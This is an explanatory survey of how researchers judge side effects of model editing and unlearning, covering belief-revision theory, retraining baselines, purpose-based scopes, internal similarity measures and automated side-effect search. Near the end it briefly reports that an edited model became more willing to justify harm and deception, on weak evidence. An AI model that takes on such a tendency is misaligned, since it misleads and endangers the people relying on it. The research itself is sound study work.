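Under the dependence rule, a fact is unrelated to the target if learning the target would not change a rational person's mind about that fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber et al., 2024) points out that this makes model editing a case of belief revision, a problem philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution.

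The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after the initials of its three authors. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes revision as two steps. The person first gives up the beliefs that conflict with the new one (contraction), then adds the new belief and its consequences (expansion). Editing a model needs both steps, while unlearning is more like contraction alone.

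AGM's conditions do little to prevent side effects. Parikh's *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (1999) lists six of them, including that the person accepts the new belief and ends up with consistent beliefs. Parikh points out that someone could meet all six by discarding every old belief whenever a new one contradicts any of them. An editor could therefore meet them by updating a model with Messi's new club and erasing everything else it had learned.

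Parikh added a condition to rule this out. Suppose a person's beliefs divide into two groups, A and B, that share no vocabulary. If the new information C uses only the vocabulary of A, then B must stay as it was:

T ∗ C = (Con(A) ∗ C) + B

Here T is the full set of beliefs, Con(A) is everything that follows from A, ∗ means revision and + means adding beliefs. In Parikh's example, someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and finds that she isn't beautiful. The person should still believe that Barbara is rich. But that belief might change if the person had also believed that Barbara got rich as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model.

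Parikh proved that every set of beliefs has a single finest division into such groups, so the condition always gives a definite answer. However, it protects only the groups that the new information doesn't concern. In another of his examples, someone believes P, "Q or R", and S, then learns that P and Q are false. S survives, but the revision procedure Parikh describes discards "Q or R", even though R could still be true. If all the facts about Messi form one group, the condition doesn't settle whether changing his club should leave his nationality unchanged.

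The division also depends on the choice of vocabulary. Parikh imagines that his children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together and neither is home yet. If he records this as "Vikram is not home" and "Uma is not home", and then learns that Uma is home, he should still believe that Vikram is out. If he records it as "they are both home or both out" and "Uma is not home", he should conclude from the same news that Vikram is home too. The two records are logically equivalent, but Vikram's whereabouts are a neighbour under the first and a consequence under the second.

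Delgrande and Peppas (2018), in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision*, give cases where the condition protects too little. Suppose we believe that Daphne has a Honda or an iPhone. That belief ties her car to her phone, so the condition doesn't protect our beliefs about her phone when we learn that she drives something else. They also consider a bird in Canada and the philosopher Plato. The two seem unrelated, but anyone who can work out that Plato is not a bird must have beliefs that connect the two vocabularies. A language model's knowledge is at least as interconnected, so the finest division might be a single group containing everything.

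Delgrande and Peppas conclude that we can't work out relevance from a person's beliefs alone. Someone has to state it separately, for example that whether Alice came to a party is independent of whether Bob did. Cohen and colleagues did much the same with the hand-written lists in RippleEdits. UniEdit's rule doesn't need such lists, but it goes wrong when two separate triples depend on each other.

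### How much evidence makes a fact related?

Most connections between facts are matters of probability and not of logic. The usual definition is that A is irrelevant to C if learning A leaves the probability of C unchanged:

P(C | A) = P(C)

In *Belief Revision and Relevance*, Gardenfors (1991) proposed that a revision should keep every belief irrelevant to the new information, but he found the definition of irrelevance he examined too weak. Under that definition, two pieces of evidence that cancel out can count as irrelevant together even though each one matters. The economist John Maynard Keynes had suggested treating a claim as relevant if anything that follows from it is relevant.

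Keynes's definition makes everything relevant to everything else. Let A be "Messi plays for Inter Miami", with probability 0.2, and let C be an independent claim about the population of Poland, with probability 0.5. "A or C" follows from A and has probability 0.6. Learning only that "A or C" is true would raise the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so the definition counts Messi's club as relevant to the population of Poland. Gardenfors shows that the problem arises even without probabilities. Given a few mild assumptions, every claim that could be either true or false becomes relevant to every other, which would leave nothing to put in a control set.

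The usual definition also has a practical problem, because it requires an unrelated fact's probability to stay exactly the same. Hase and colleagues ask how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous once we learn that it is a vertebrate. The probability should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. A researcher could count a fact as unrelated if its probability changes by less than some limit, but rationality alone doesn't determine that limit.

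The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Suppose a model confuses Inter Miami with Inter Milan and thinks the club plays in Italy. If an edit then teaches it that Messi plays for Inter Miami, it would be rational for the model to place him in the Italian league. A benchmark would mark that answer wrong, even though the error came from an older belief rather than the edit. Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's background beliefs before blaming the editing method, and they know of no earlier editing study that did.

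### Why false edits have no single set of consequences

Many benchmark edits are deliberately false, and it is often unclear what else would be true if they were true. Suppose we edit a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Lewis's proposal to choose the possibility most similar to the actual world, but often none is clearly the most similar.

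Parikh illustrates the same difficulty with two imaginary countries. If I believe that Saturnia is hot and Urania is cold, then learn that their climates are very similar, I have to give up one of those beliefs, but AGM doesn't determine which.

Editing a single fact triple can be just as ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues include the language spoken in Rome among the facts that should change if Rome is moved from Italy to France. That makes sense if Rome had always been French, but if France had annexed the city last year, most Romans would still speak Italian. The edit doesn't specify a history, so the language could be either a consequence of the edit or a neighbouring fact that should stay the same. More extreme edits are even harder to judge. Hase and colleagues ask whether, if the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

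An edit also gives no source for the new fact. A rational person who was told that the Space Needle is in London would probably doubt the speaker rather than change their belief about where it is, but editing benchmarks usually treat the new fact as certain.

One practical response is to use only control questions whose answers are the same on every plausible reading of the edit. For example, a control question could ask what year Rome hosted the Summer Olympics (1960), but not what language is spoken there.

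#### A small world with known answers

Hase and colleagues also built a setting in which the right consequences are known. They generated sentences about a simplified world based on Wikidata, with 100,000 true facts, and trained an 83-million-parameter language model on them from scratch. They chose in advance which relations depend on which, so that, for example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation.

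They fitted a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities by counting evidence, to the same sentences. It supplies the correct probability of each claim before and after an edit. For someone's occupation, the calculation is

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

with the sum running over all schools. In one version, an edit counts as 1,000 new observations of the new fact. In another, it counts as just enough observations to make the fact at least 95% probable.

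One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. According to the Bayesian model, her most likely occupation should then change from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make that change. The table shows how often the two models' answers matched across all the edits that should have changed a dependent fact in this way.

| Question | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
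|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| A dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The edited relation for another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98 | 98 |

The editing method had almost no effect on other subjects, but it also failed to update the dependent facts. If the model mostly kept its old answers, a benchmark that treated occupation as unrelated to education would have given this method a nearly perfect locality score.

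The comparison works because the researchers chose the dependencies themselves. No complete list of dependencies exists for the real world, so the dependence rule is most useful where the connections are clear, such as the one between Messi's club and his league.

### What retraining would have changed

For unlearning, a model retrained without the forget set can serve as the reference, so no list of dependencies is needed. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses this reference to define collateral forgetting as damage to examples that are outside the forget set and that retraining would have preserved.

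The table applies their definition to a question that the original model answered correctly.

| Retrained model | Unlearned model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Collateral forgetting |
| Wrong | Wrong | Not collateral forgetting, because removing the data would have cost this answer anyway |
| Wrong | Right | A difference from retraining, but no loss |

A comparison with the original model alone would count the first two rows as the same loss.

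#### Why similar examples suffer more

Dolgova and Stich show mathematically why collateral forgetting concentrates near the forget set. Their simplest case is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a list of features. They use gradient ascent to delete one example, x_f.

Each step of size η multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where ‖x_f‖ is the length of its feature vector. The same step also shifts the prediction for a kept example, x_q, in proportion to the inner product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩, which measures how much the two examples overlap. After T steps, the expected squared error on the kept example exceeds the retrained model's by approximately

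excess = ⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data and

c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

In this expression, the raised T is the number of steps. Because c is the same for every kept example, differences in damage come from the squared overlap.

Suppose all the examples have length 1, and two kept examples have cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the deleted one. With ten steps of size 0.05, c is about 2.54. The excess error is about 2.06σ² for the first kept example and 0.025σ² for the second, a ratio of 81 to 1. The formula leaves out terms that shrink as the dataset grows. In a small dataset, those terms could be larger than the second example's excess error, so the ratio holds only when the dataset is large.

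Because the overlap is squared, an intervention damages an example with a similarity of −0.9 as much as one with a similarity of 0.9. If researchers built a control set by ranking examples from most to least similar, they would place the −0.9 example at the bottom, where they expect the least damage.

Dolgova and Stich also analyse a method that trains the model on random labels for the deleted examples and correct labels for all the kept ones. In a simplified setting, with enough training, the model's predictions for the kept examples match the retrained model's, but its predictions for new examples that overlap with the deleted ones can still differ. Testing an unlearned model on the kept examples can therefore miss damage, even when it was trained on all of them.

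#### Missing couches

They then tested image classifiers. After they deleted the nines from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the digits closest to nine in the network's internal representation lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

For a harder test, they used CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and deleted half the training images of couches. The other half remained, so a retrained model should still recognise couches. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted examples affected the model's parameters and removes that effect.

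| Method | All kept images | Kept couches | Deleted couches | All new images | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 70.8 | 43.0 |

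Influence unlearning came within 0.3 points of retraining on all kept images but fell 25 points short of it on kept couches. After either gradient ascent or influence unlearning, the model recognised deleted and kept couches about equally well. Both methods had made the model worse at recognising couches in general, when they should have removed only the influence of the deleted photographs.

The retrained model still recognised 47.4% of the deleted couches because it had learned from similar photographs. A score of zero on the forget set would therefore be too low.

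Dolgova and Stich's own method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the 1,000 kept images most similar to the deleted ones, then uses its predictions as targets for the deleted images. This brought the unlearned model closer to a retrained one on most measures, although assigning random labels came closer on new couch images. The retrained models' accuracy on those images had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across runs, so a small difference from their average isn't good evidence of damage.

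#### Where the retraining rule fails

The biggest practical problem is computing time. Retraining this small image network took about 26 minutes, while the unlearning methods took between 2 seconds and 6 minutes. Retraining a large language model takes far more computation, and researchers would need a new reference for every forget set, preferably with several runs. TOFU avoids most of this computation by repeating only the short round of training on its invented authors.

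The rule can also protect information that the intervention was meant to remove. Suppose a woman asks a company to remove her phone number from a model, and the company puts only the page she names in the forget set. If the number also appears on three other pages, the retrained model may still produce it. An unlearned model that no longer produces the number would then count as damaged.

The rule doesn't fit edits that insert new facts, because removing documents wouldn't teach a model that Messi plays for Inter Miami. Researchers could instead train a model on documents rewritten to include the new fact. But they would have to decide whether to also rewrite the pages about his league and his home, which is the question the rule was supposed to answer.

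### What the purpose requires

The third rule is based on the reason for the intervention. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to unlearning in a benchmark called KnowUnDo. The benchmark divides knowledge about a person or book into an Unlearn Scope, which the model should forget, and a Retention Scope, which it should keep. Everything outside both scopes should also stay the same. For J. K. Rowling, the model should forget where she lives but still be able to name her best-known work.

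Tian and colleagues base the scopes on US copyright law, the California Consumer Privacy Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. For the privacy questions, they use invented authors to avoid handling real private data.

| Subject | Unlearn Scope | Retention Scope | Questions (unlearn / retain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 books | Rewriting or extending the book | Reviews, recommendations and basic information; books out of copyright | 477 / 1,113 |
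| 60 invented authors | Parents, email and home address | Name, genre, birth details and awards | 510 / 549 |

These control questions are very close to the target because they concern the same book or author. The next table shows results, in percent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the invented authors. Three of the methods are versions of gradient ascent. One of these also trains on questions from the Retention Scope, and another on data from a different domain.

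| Method | Private details forgotten | Public details kept | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 45.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.6 | 2.5 | 33.1 |
| With questions from the Retention Scope | 90.4 | 66.0 | 44.0 |
| With data from a different domain | 97.7 | 2.4 | 42.0 |
| MemFlex | 83.0 | 81.8 | 44.4 |

Training on data from a different domain kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of the original, but the model lost nearly all of the authors' public details. MemFlex, the team's method, changes only the parts of the network where the gradients for the two scopes point in different directions. It preserved the most public details but also removed the fewest private ones.

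Software may not reliably tell the two scopes apart, even after people have defined them. Tian and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to do this. It identified 83.6% of the questions about private details, but only 51.3% after they put a standard opening, beginning "You are a helpful assistant", before each question.

Drawing the line takes judgement too. Tian and colleagues chose to put parents in the scope to be forgotten and awards in the scope to be kept, since the laws don't list which facts belong in each. They acknowledge that their scopes are incomplete and don't cover the laws of other countries. The categories also don't suit every author. The novelist Joe Hill is publicly known to be the son of Stephen King, so forgetting his parents would remove a well-known fact about his career.

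The copyright scopes have a different problem because they separate uses of knowledge, sometimes without separating the knowledge itself. A model needs to know a novel's plot both to write a sequel, which it should no longer do, and to review the book, which it should still do. Removing the plot would prevent both. Training the model to refuse requests for sequels would fit the purpose better, but the model would not have forgotten anything.

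However, of the three rules, only the purpose rule applies directly to steering, where there is often no new fact to learn and no data to delete. It can settle cases like the half-written Python function in the C# experiment.

### One question with three right answers

In a constructed example, a novelist has moved from Cork to Dublin. Only one page in the training data connects her with Dublin, and it gives her new street address. Several older pages list her as living in Cork. She asks the developer to remove her address from the model, and the developer puts the new page in the forget set. Before unlearning, the model answers "Dublin" when asked which city she lives in. What should it answer afterwards?

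| Rule | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Dublin | A person can give up a belief about her street address without doubting the city |
| Retraining | Cork | Only the older pages remain |
| Purpose | No answer | Where she lives is private |

A control set that lists "Dublin" as the correct answer would count both other responses as damage. For a privacy request, the purpose should take priority, because a model that still names her city has not fully protected her. But a researcher measuring how closely an unlearning method imitates retraining should expect "Cork", even though it is out of date.

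## Can the model's own internals define relatedness?

Each of those rules requires something from outside the model: knowledge of which facts depend on which, a second training run, or a decision about what the change is for. Researchers can instead measure how much two facts overlap inside the model. If the parameters that store Messi's club also store his league, editing one fact will probably affect the other, whether or not the other should change.

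### Comparing gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared facts by their gradients. Here, a fact's gradient is the direction that raises the probability of its answer fastest, which is roughly how the parameters would start to move if someone trained the model on that fact. The similarity of facts x and y is the cosine of the angle between their gradients, g_x and g_y:

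GradSim(x, y) = ⟨g_x, g_y⟩ / (‖g_x‖ · ‖g_y‖)

The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The table shows a made-up example of a model with two parameters. The last column gives the effect of moving the parameters by 0.001 × (3, 4), a small step towards learning Messi's club.

| Fact | Gradient | Similarity to Messi's club | Change in the answer's probability |
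|---|---|---|---|
| Messi's club | (3, 4) | 1 | +0.025 |
| Messi's league | (4, 3) | 0.96 | +0.024 |
| The population of Poland | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| Another player's club | (−3, −4) | −1 | −0.025 |

A real edit is a larger change and often alters only part of the network, so the cosine is a rough guide to its effects.

Qin and colleagues tested the measure on RippleEdits. In their example, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, so his language should change from English to Arabic. They computed the similarity between the two original facts, then measured how far the edit moved the model towards the right new answer. The table shows the correlations (Pearson's r) between the similarity and the size of that move.

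| Model, editor and edits | Rise in log-probability of the right answer | The same rise, divided by the rise for the edited fact | Share of sampled answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, popular subjects | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT, popular subjects | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, popular subjects | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, recent facts | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

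The paper emphasises the highest figure, 0.85, but three of the four correlations in that column are close to zero. A few extreme values probably explain the near-zero correlations, because the division gives very large results when an edit barely worked. The rank correlations for those three were between 0.46 and 0.64.

These correlations measure how well an edit spreads to its consequences, not how much harm it does. The failures Qin and colleagues examined are more relevant to side effects. After the edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a fact and its negation were very similar, and editing raised both probabilities almost in step. Models also gave "Syria" as the language DiCaprio speaks, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit's gradient than the one for the correct answer, "Arabic", was.

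The opposite happened across languages. When the researchers changed a fact in a bilingual model using English, the model often kept its old answer in Chinese, and the similarity between the English and Chinese versions of a fact was mostly near zero. By this measure, a sentence can be much more closely related to its contradiction than to its translation.

### Later tests of internal similarity

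Gradient similarity did less well in a broader test. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) collected 11,427 facts on many subjects. For each of three models, they sampled 1,000 pairs, each with an edited fact and a control fact, and measured how much five editing methods changed the model's output for the control fact. The rank correlation between gradient similarity and these changes ranged from 0.31 to 0.69.

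The paper's own measure, CLaRE, reached 0.70 to 0.92. It is the cosine between the model's activations for the two facts, taken at the last word of each subject in one middle layer. It also takes much less compute, because it uses no gradients.

Both ranges may overstate how well the measures would work on randomly chosen facts, because the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of changes. The paper also gives conflicting CLaRE correlations for Llama 3, with 0.80 to 0.88 in one table and 0.62 to 0.71 in another for what should be the same comparison.

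Another limitation is that Baser and colleagues counted every change to a control fact, whether an improvement or an error. Huang and colleagues separated the two in their study of five editors on GPT-J by deciding in advance which facts should change. With most editors, higher gradient similarity went with more correct updates, but its link to damage was weaker. Damage rose most clearly when the facts to be preserved were close together in the model's activations. A measure that predicts useful spread well may therefore predict harm poorly.

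Similarity can also fail to predict damage. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) tested whether the similarity between new tasks and earlier training examples predicted which examples a small model, OLMo-1B, forgot as it learned those tasks. None of the similarity measures had a correlation with forgetting above 0.1. Learning a whole task is a much broader change than editing one fact, so this result doesn't contradict the editing results, but it is a reason to recheck the measure for each kind of intervention.

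### Separating two subjects inside the model

Correlations like these can't show whether shared internals cause the damage, because facts that share internals often share a topic or wording too. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this more directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles, but varied how separate biology was from everything else inside each model.

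The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads. Training on a biology article updated only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched that part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. Across the six models, they used this method for between 0% and 100% of training. In models trained this way for longer, the activations for biology articles were further from those for other articles.

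Wybitul and colleagues then used the same three methods and data to make every model unlearn biology. They compared the models once each one's error on biology had risen by the same amount. The table shows how much more the retained knowledge degraded in the model with no separation than in the most separated models.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Cost on unrelated subjects | Cost on medicine, chemistry and earth science |
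|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises error on biology, most of all for words the model predicts confidently | About 4 times higher | About 4 times higher |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology texts in a random direction | About 4 times higher | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on the retained texts while pushing the parameters away from their original values | About 1.3 times higher | Slightly higher |

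The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between two small losses. For weight divergence regularization, the error ranges overlapped. The six models fell into two groups, with a large jump in separation between 40% and 60%, so the experiment doesn't show that damage falls steadily as separation grows.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. A likely one is where the models store a subject, since the technique was designed to concentrate it in a few parameters. The experiment still rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as the explanation.

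It also shows that internal relatedness depends on how a model was trained. The logical connections between biology and history are the same for all six models, but unlearning biology did up to four times as much harm in some models as in others.

How the training text groups facts matters too. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same facts about invented people, either in separate sentences or in passages that combined many facts about one person. Removing a single fact while keeping the others was harder when the facts had appeared in the same passage. A man's job and his father's name can therefore become entangled in a model just because they shared a paragraph in the training text.

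### Distance from the forget set

In unlearning, researchers can measure how far each retained item lies from the forget set as a whole. *What Should LLMs Forget*, from October 2026, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the model's activation vector for a retained item, μ is the average vector for the forget set, and Σ describes how the forget set's vectors vary. A difference between h and μ counts for less in directions where the forget set's vectors vary widely.

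The study compared the wording of the model's answers before and after unlearning, and found greater loss on retained items closer to the forget set. Unlearning hardly changed the ranking of items by distance (rank correlation 0.998), so a tester could compute the distances beforehand.

The study also used the distances to reduce the damage by training more often on the closest retained items. This raised the score on RWKU's neighbours from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The original model scored 87.6.

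*GONE* reports a similar pattern for retained facts chosen to be more than three links away from the forgotten fact in a graph of facts. Some of them were still close to the forgotten fact in the model's activations. After unlearning, the quarter of retained facts closest to the forget set had an average answer probability of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the most distant quarter. The comparison covers only the unlearned model, so part of that gap may have existed before unlearning.

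These results fit Dolgova and Stich's theorem, which links damage to the squared overlap with the deleted example.

### When some loss is unavoidable

Even an ideal method can't always avoid damage. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when a single unlearning step must harm the retain set. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the model's error on the forget and retain sets. The step can have a length of at most R, and it has to raise the error on the forget set by at least Q. Some loss on the retain set is then unavoidable if

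⟨g_r, g_f⟩ > √(‖g_r‖² · ‖g_f‖² − Q² · ‖g_r‖² / R²)

Dividing both sides by the lengths of the gradients gives a simpler condition:

cos(g_r, g_f) > √(1 − q²), where q = Q / (R · ‖g_f‖)

The value q is the amount of forgetting required, as a share of the most a step of that length could achieve. If the researcher requires half of the maximum, loss is unavoidable once the cosine exceeds 0.87. At 90% of the maximum the threshold falls to 0.44, and at 10% it rises to 0.995. Whether two sets of data are separable can therefore depend on how much forgetting the researcher requires at each step.

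The condition treats the model as approximately linear over a small step, so it applies to one step at a time. Later steps may recover the loss. The condition also uses the average error on the retain set, and a step could leave that average unchanged by making the model worse on the target's neighbours and better on everything else.

An unavoidable loss can also be desirable. In a test with Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues compared two retain sets, one of which included paraphrases of the facts to be forgotten. The average inner product of the gradients was 0.00061 with the paraphrases and 0.00040 without them. Unlearning was harder with the paraphrases, as they expected, but a model that has forgotten a fact should fail on its paraphrases too. The condition doesn't determine what belongs in the retain set, so the researcher still has to decide.

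### Could every side effect be excused?

Suppose a researcher edits a model's fact about Messi's club and checks for side effects on a control set of 100 facts that should stay the same. The edit changes 12 of the 20 facts whose internal similarity to the edited fact exceeds 0.7, and 1 of the other 80. Specificity is 87% on the full set. If the researcher counts the 20 similar facts as related and removes them, specificity rises to almost 99%, although the edited model is the same.

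Defining relatedness by shared internals is circular. Sharing internals with the target makes damage likely, and under this definition it is also the reason not to count that damage. If everything entangled with the target inside the model counts as related, a researcher can excuse almost any side effect.

If damage to facts entangled with the edited one is excused, an editing method could damage many facts without lowering its score. In GPT-J, Baser and colleagues found that Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of their collection. One cluster of entangled facts contained 1,149 facts about 397 different subjects.

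The definition would also favour badly organised models. Of the six models that unlearned biology, the one with no separation was damaged most and would also have had the most damage excused. Yet an editor that correctly updated DiCaprio's citizenship in Chinese could lose points, because the Chinese version of the fact would count as unrelated.

The right consequences of an edit can depend on the model. If a model already wrongly places Inter Miami in Italy, an edit that moves Messi to that club can reasonably lead it to place him in the Italian league, because where a club plays is evidence about its players' league. Overlapping activations are not evidence about Messi, so they can explain why an answer changed without making the new answer reasonable.

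The user gets a wrong answer whatever the explanation, but the explanation can affect what is to blame. If no unlearning step could have avoided the loss, the fault lies with asking the model to forget that much or with how it was trained, not with the unlearning method.

Ablation is a partial exception, because finding out which subjects share a group of attention heads may be the purpose of the experiment.

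### Using similarity to decide where to look

The papers on internal similarity don't propose excusing damage this way. Baser and colleagues instead recommend that editors protect the facts most entangled with the target and that testers check those facts first. On this view, a tester uses similarity to find likely damage and another rule to decide what should have stayed the same.

This is a good way to save effort. In the constructed Messi example, testing only the 20 most similar facts would find 12 of the 13 changes with a fifth of the questions.

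In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict, before any unlearning, how much it would harm a language model's knowledge of other passages. They built 100 forget sets from ten groups of Wikipedia passages and trained simple statistical models to predict the harm from unlearning each set. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions explained 75% to 82% of the variation in harm when the forget set came from a group left out of the statistical models' training. On a final group held back from the start, they explained 57% to 71%.

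Su and colleagues offer this as an early warning and say it doesn't replace testing afterwards. Their predictions relied mainly on the texts and on embeddings from a separate model, so a tester may not always need access to the internals of the model being changed.

The approach avoids the circularity only if the tester decides what should stay the same without using the similarity scores, as Huang and colleagues did. The tester therefore still needs the rules of dependence, retraining and purpose to decide what counts as unrelated. After an edit to Messi's club, a tester can use similarity to choose the population of Poland as something to check, but the answer should stay the same because his transfer doesn't affect it.

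Testing only the most similar items would also miss some damage. In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 for other passages in the same group and 2.9 for passages in the other nine groups. Those nine groups had the smallest loss per question but contain far more material, so most of the total damage could be there. A tester needs some randomly chosen questions as well.

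The two kinds of question need separate scores, because specificity in the Messi example is only 40% on the 20 most similar facts but 87% on all 100.

Similarity is a less reliable guide to side effects when the unlearning method has already used it. *What Should LLMs Forget* gives the closest retained items extra protection during training. A tester who then checked only the closest items by the same measure would be checking the ones most protected from damage.

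## Can side effects be found without a control set chosen in advance?

Internal similarity can help a tester decide which known facts to check, but the change may damage something nobody thought to list. A tester can instead collect the original and changed models' answers to a broad range of prompts, look for differences, and decide afterwards which ones matter. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automate this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*.

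### From answers to tested descriptions

Their method has five steps:

1. A program groups prompts by meaning, unless the collection already comes in categories.
2. The original and changed models answer the same prompts.
3. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes in up to 100 words how they differ.
4. A second language model, the judge, reads the description and one new answer, without knowing which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model.
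5. A statistical test checks whether these ratings separate the two models better than chance.

The method doesn't need an answer key at any step. It tests a description on new answers, which come from prompts that GPT-5 hasn't seen, so the description can't pass just by fitting the first 20 answers.

Pope and colleagues measure how well a description works by its AUC. The AUC is the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

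The prompts come from three existing collections. Persona contains statements about values and personality in 135 categories, and the model is asked whether it would say each one. BOLD contains the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The researchers divided BOLD into 50 groups and TruthfulQA into 15.

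### Limiting false discoveries

Each description gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the description were useless for telling the models apart. Even if all 135 Persona descriptions were useless, about seven would pass a p-value cutoff of 0.05 by chance.

To prevent this, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank i a limit of

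(i/M) · q, where q = 0.05

The researcher finds the last p-value within its limit, then accepts that description and every one ranked above it. The table shows a made-up example with ten descriptions.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Accepted |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | Accepted |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Accepted |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Accepted |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | Rejected |
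| 6–10 | Above 0.2 | 0.030–0.050 | Rejected |

The second description exceeds its own limit but still passes because the fourth is within its limit. Without a correction, the fifth would have passed too. A stricter rule that divides 0.05 by ten would have accepted only the first. If the tests are independent or positively correlated, the correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries among accepted descriptions at or below 5%.

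A false discovery here is a description that doesn't help to tell the models apart. An accepted description can still be partly wrong, since it often combines several differences and can be accepted when only some of them are real. Another step summarises the accepted descriptions as themes, and Pope and colleagues did not test the themes separately.

### What the search found

They studied three interventions. The largest was training Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The others were ten ROME edits to Llama-3-8B and unlearning Harry Potter in Llama-2-7B. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

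| Intervention | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) | Average AUC of accepted descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Ten edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

The edits had the strangest effects. One edit changed the theatre director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another placed a death in Tajikistan. The edited model then often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. In one group of BOLD prompts, it described entertainers as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. That description had an AUC of 0.88 within its group but only 0.56 on other groups.

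It is hard to imagine anyone writing a control question for this in advance. The ten edits scored 80% on average on the usual locality questions, which suggests some damage but doesn't show what kind. On a yes-or-no version of Persona, the probability of agreeing shifted by only about 0.015 on average.

Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model became more willing to justify harm and deception. The evidence for this is much weaker, as the examples they give have AUCs of about 0.6 or less.

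After unlearning, the model more often left BOLD sentences unfinished or completed them with vague or incorrect statements. None of the accepted descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. However, whether a description was accepted depended heavily on the judge. In a comparison of judges across all three collections, ten descriptions passed with the usual judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, but only one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two with GPT-5-nano. The other two judges may be less sensitive, but the number of accepted descriptions clearly doesn't measure how much damage occurred.

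### Known differences and absent ones

To test the method on a known difference, Pope and colleagues instructed one of two identical models to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music. They tested each of 36 traits four times, using only prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one accepted description identified the trait. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed it. The share ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed, to 88% for a desire to influence the world.

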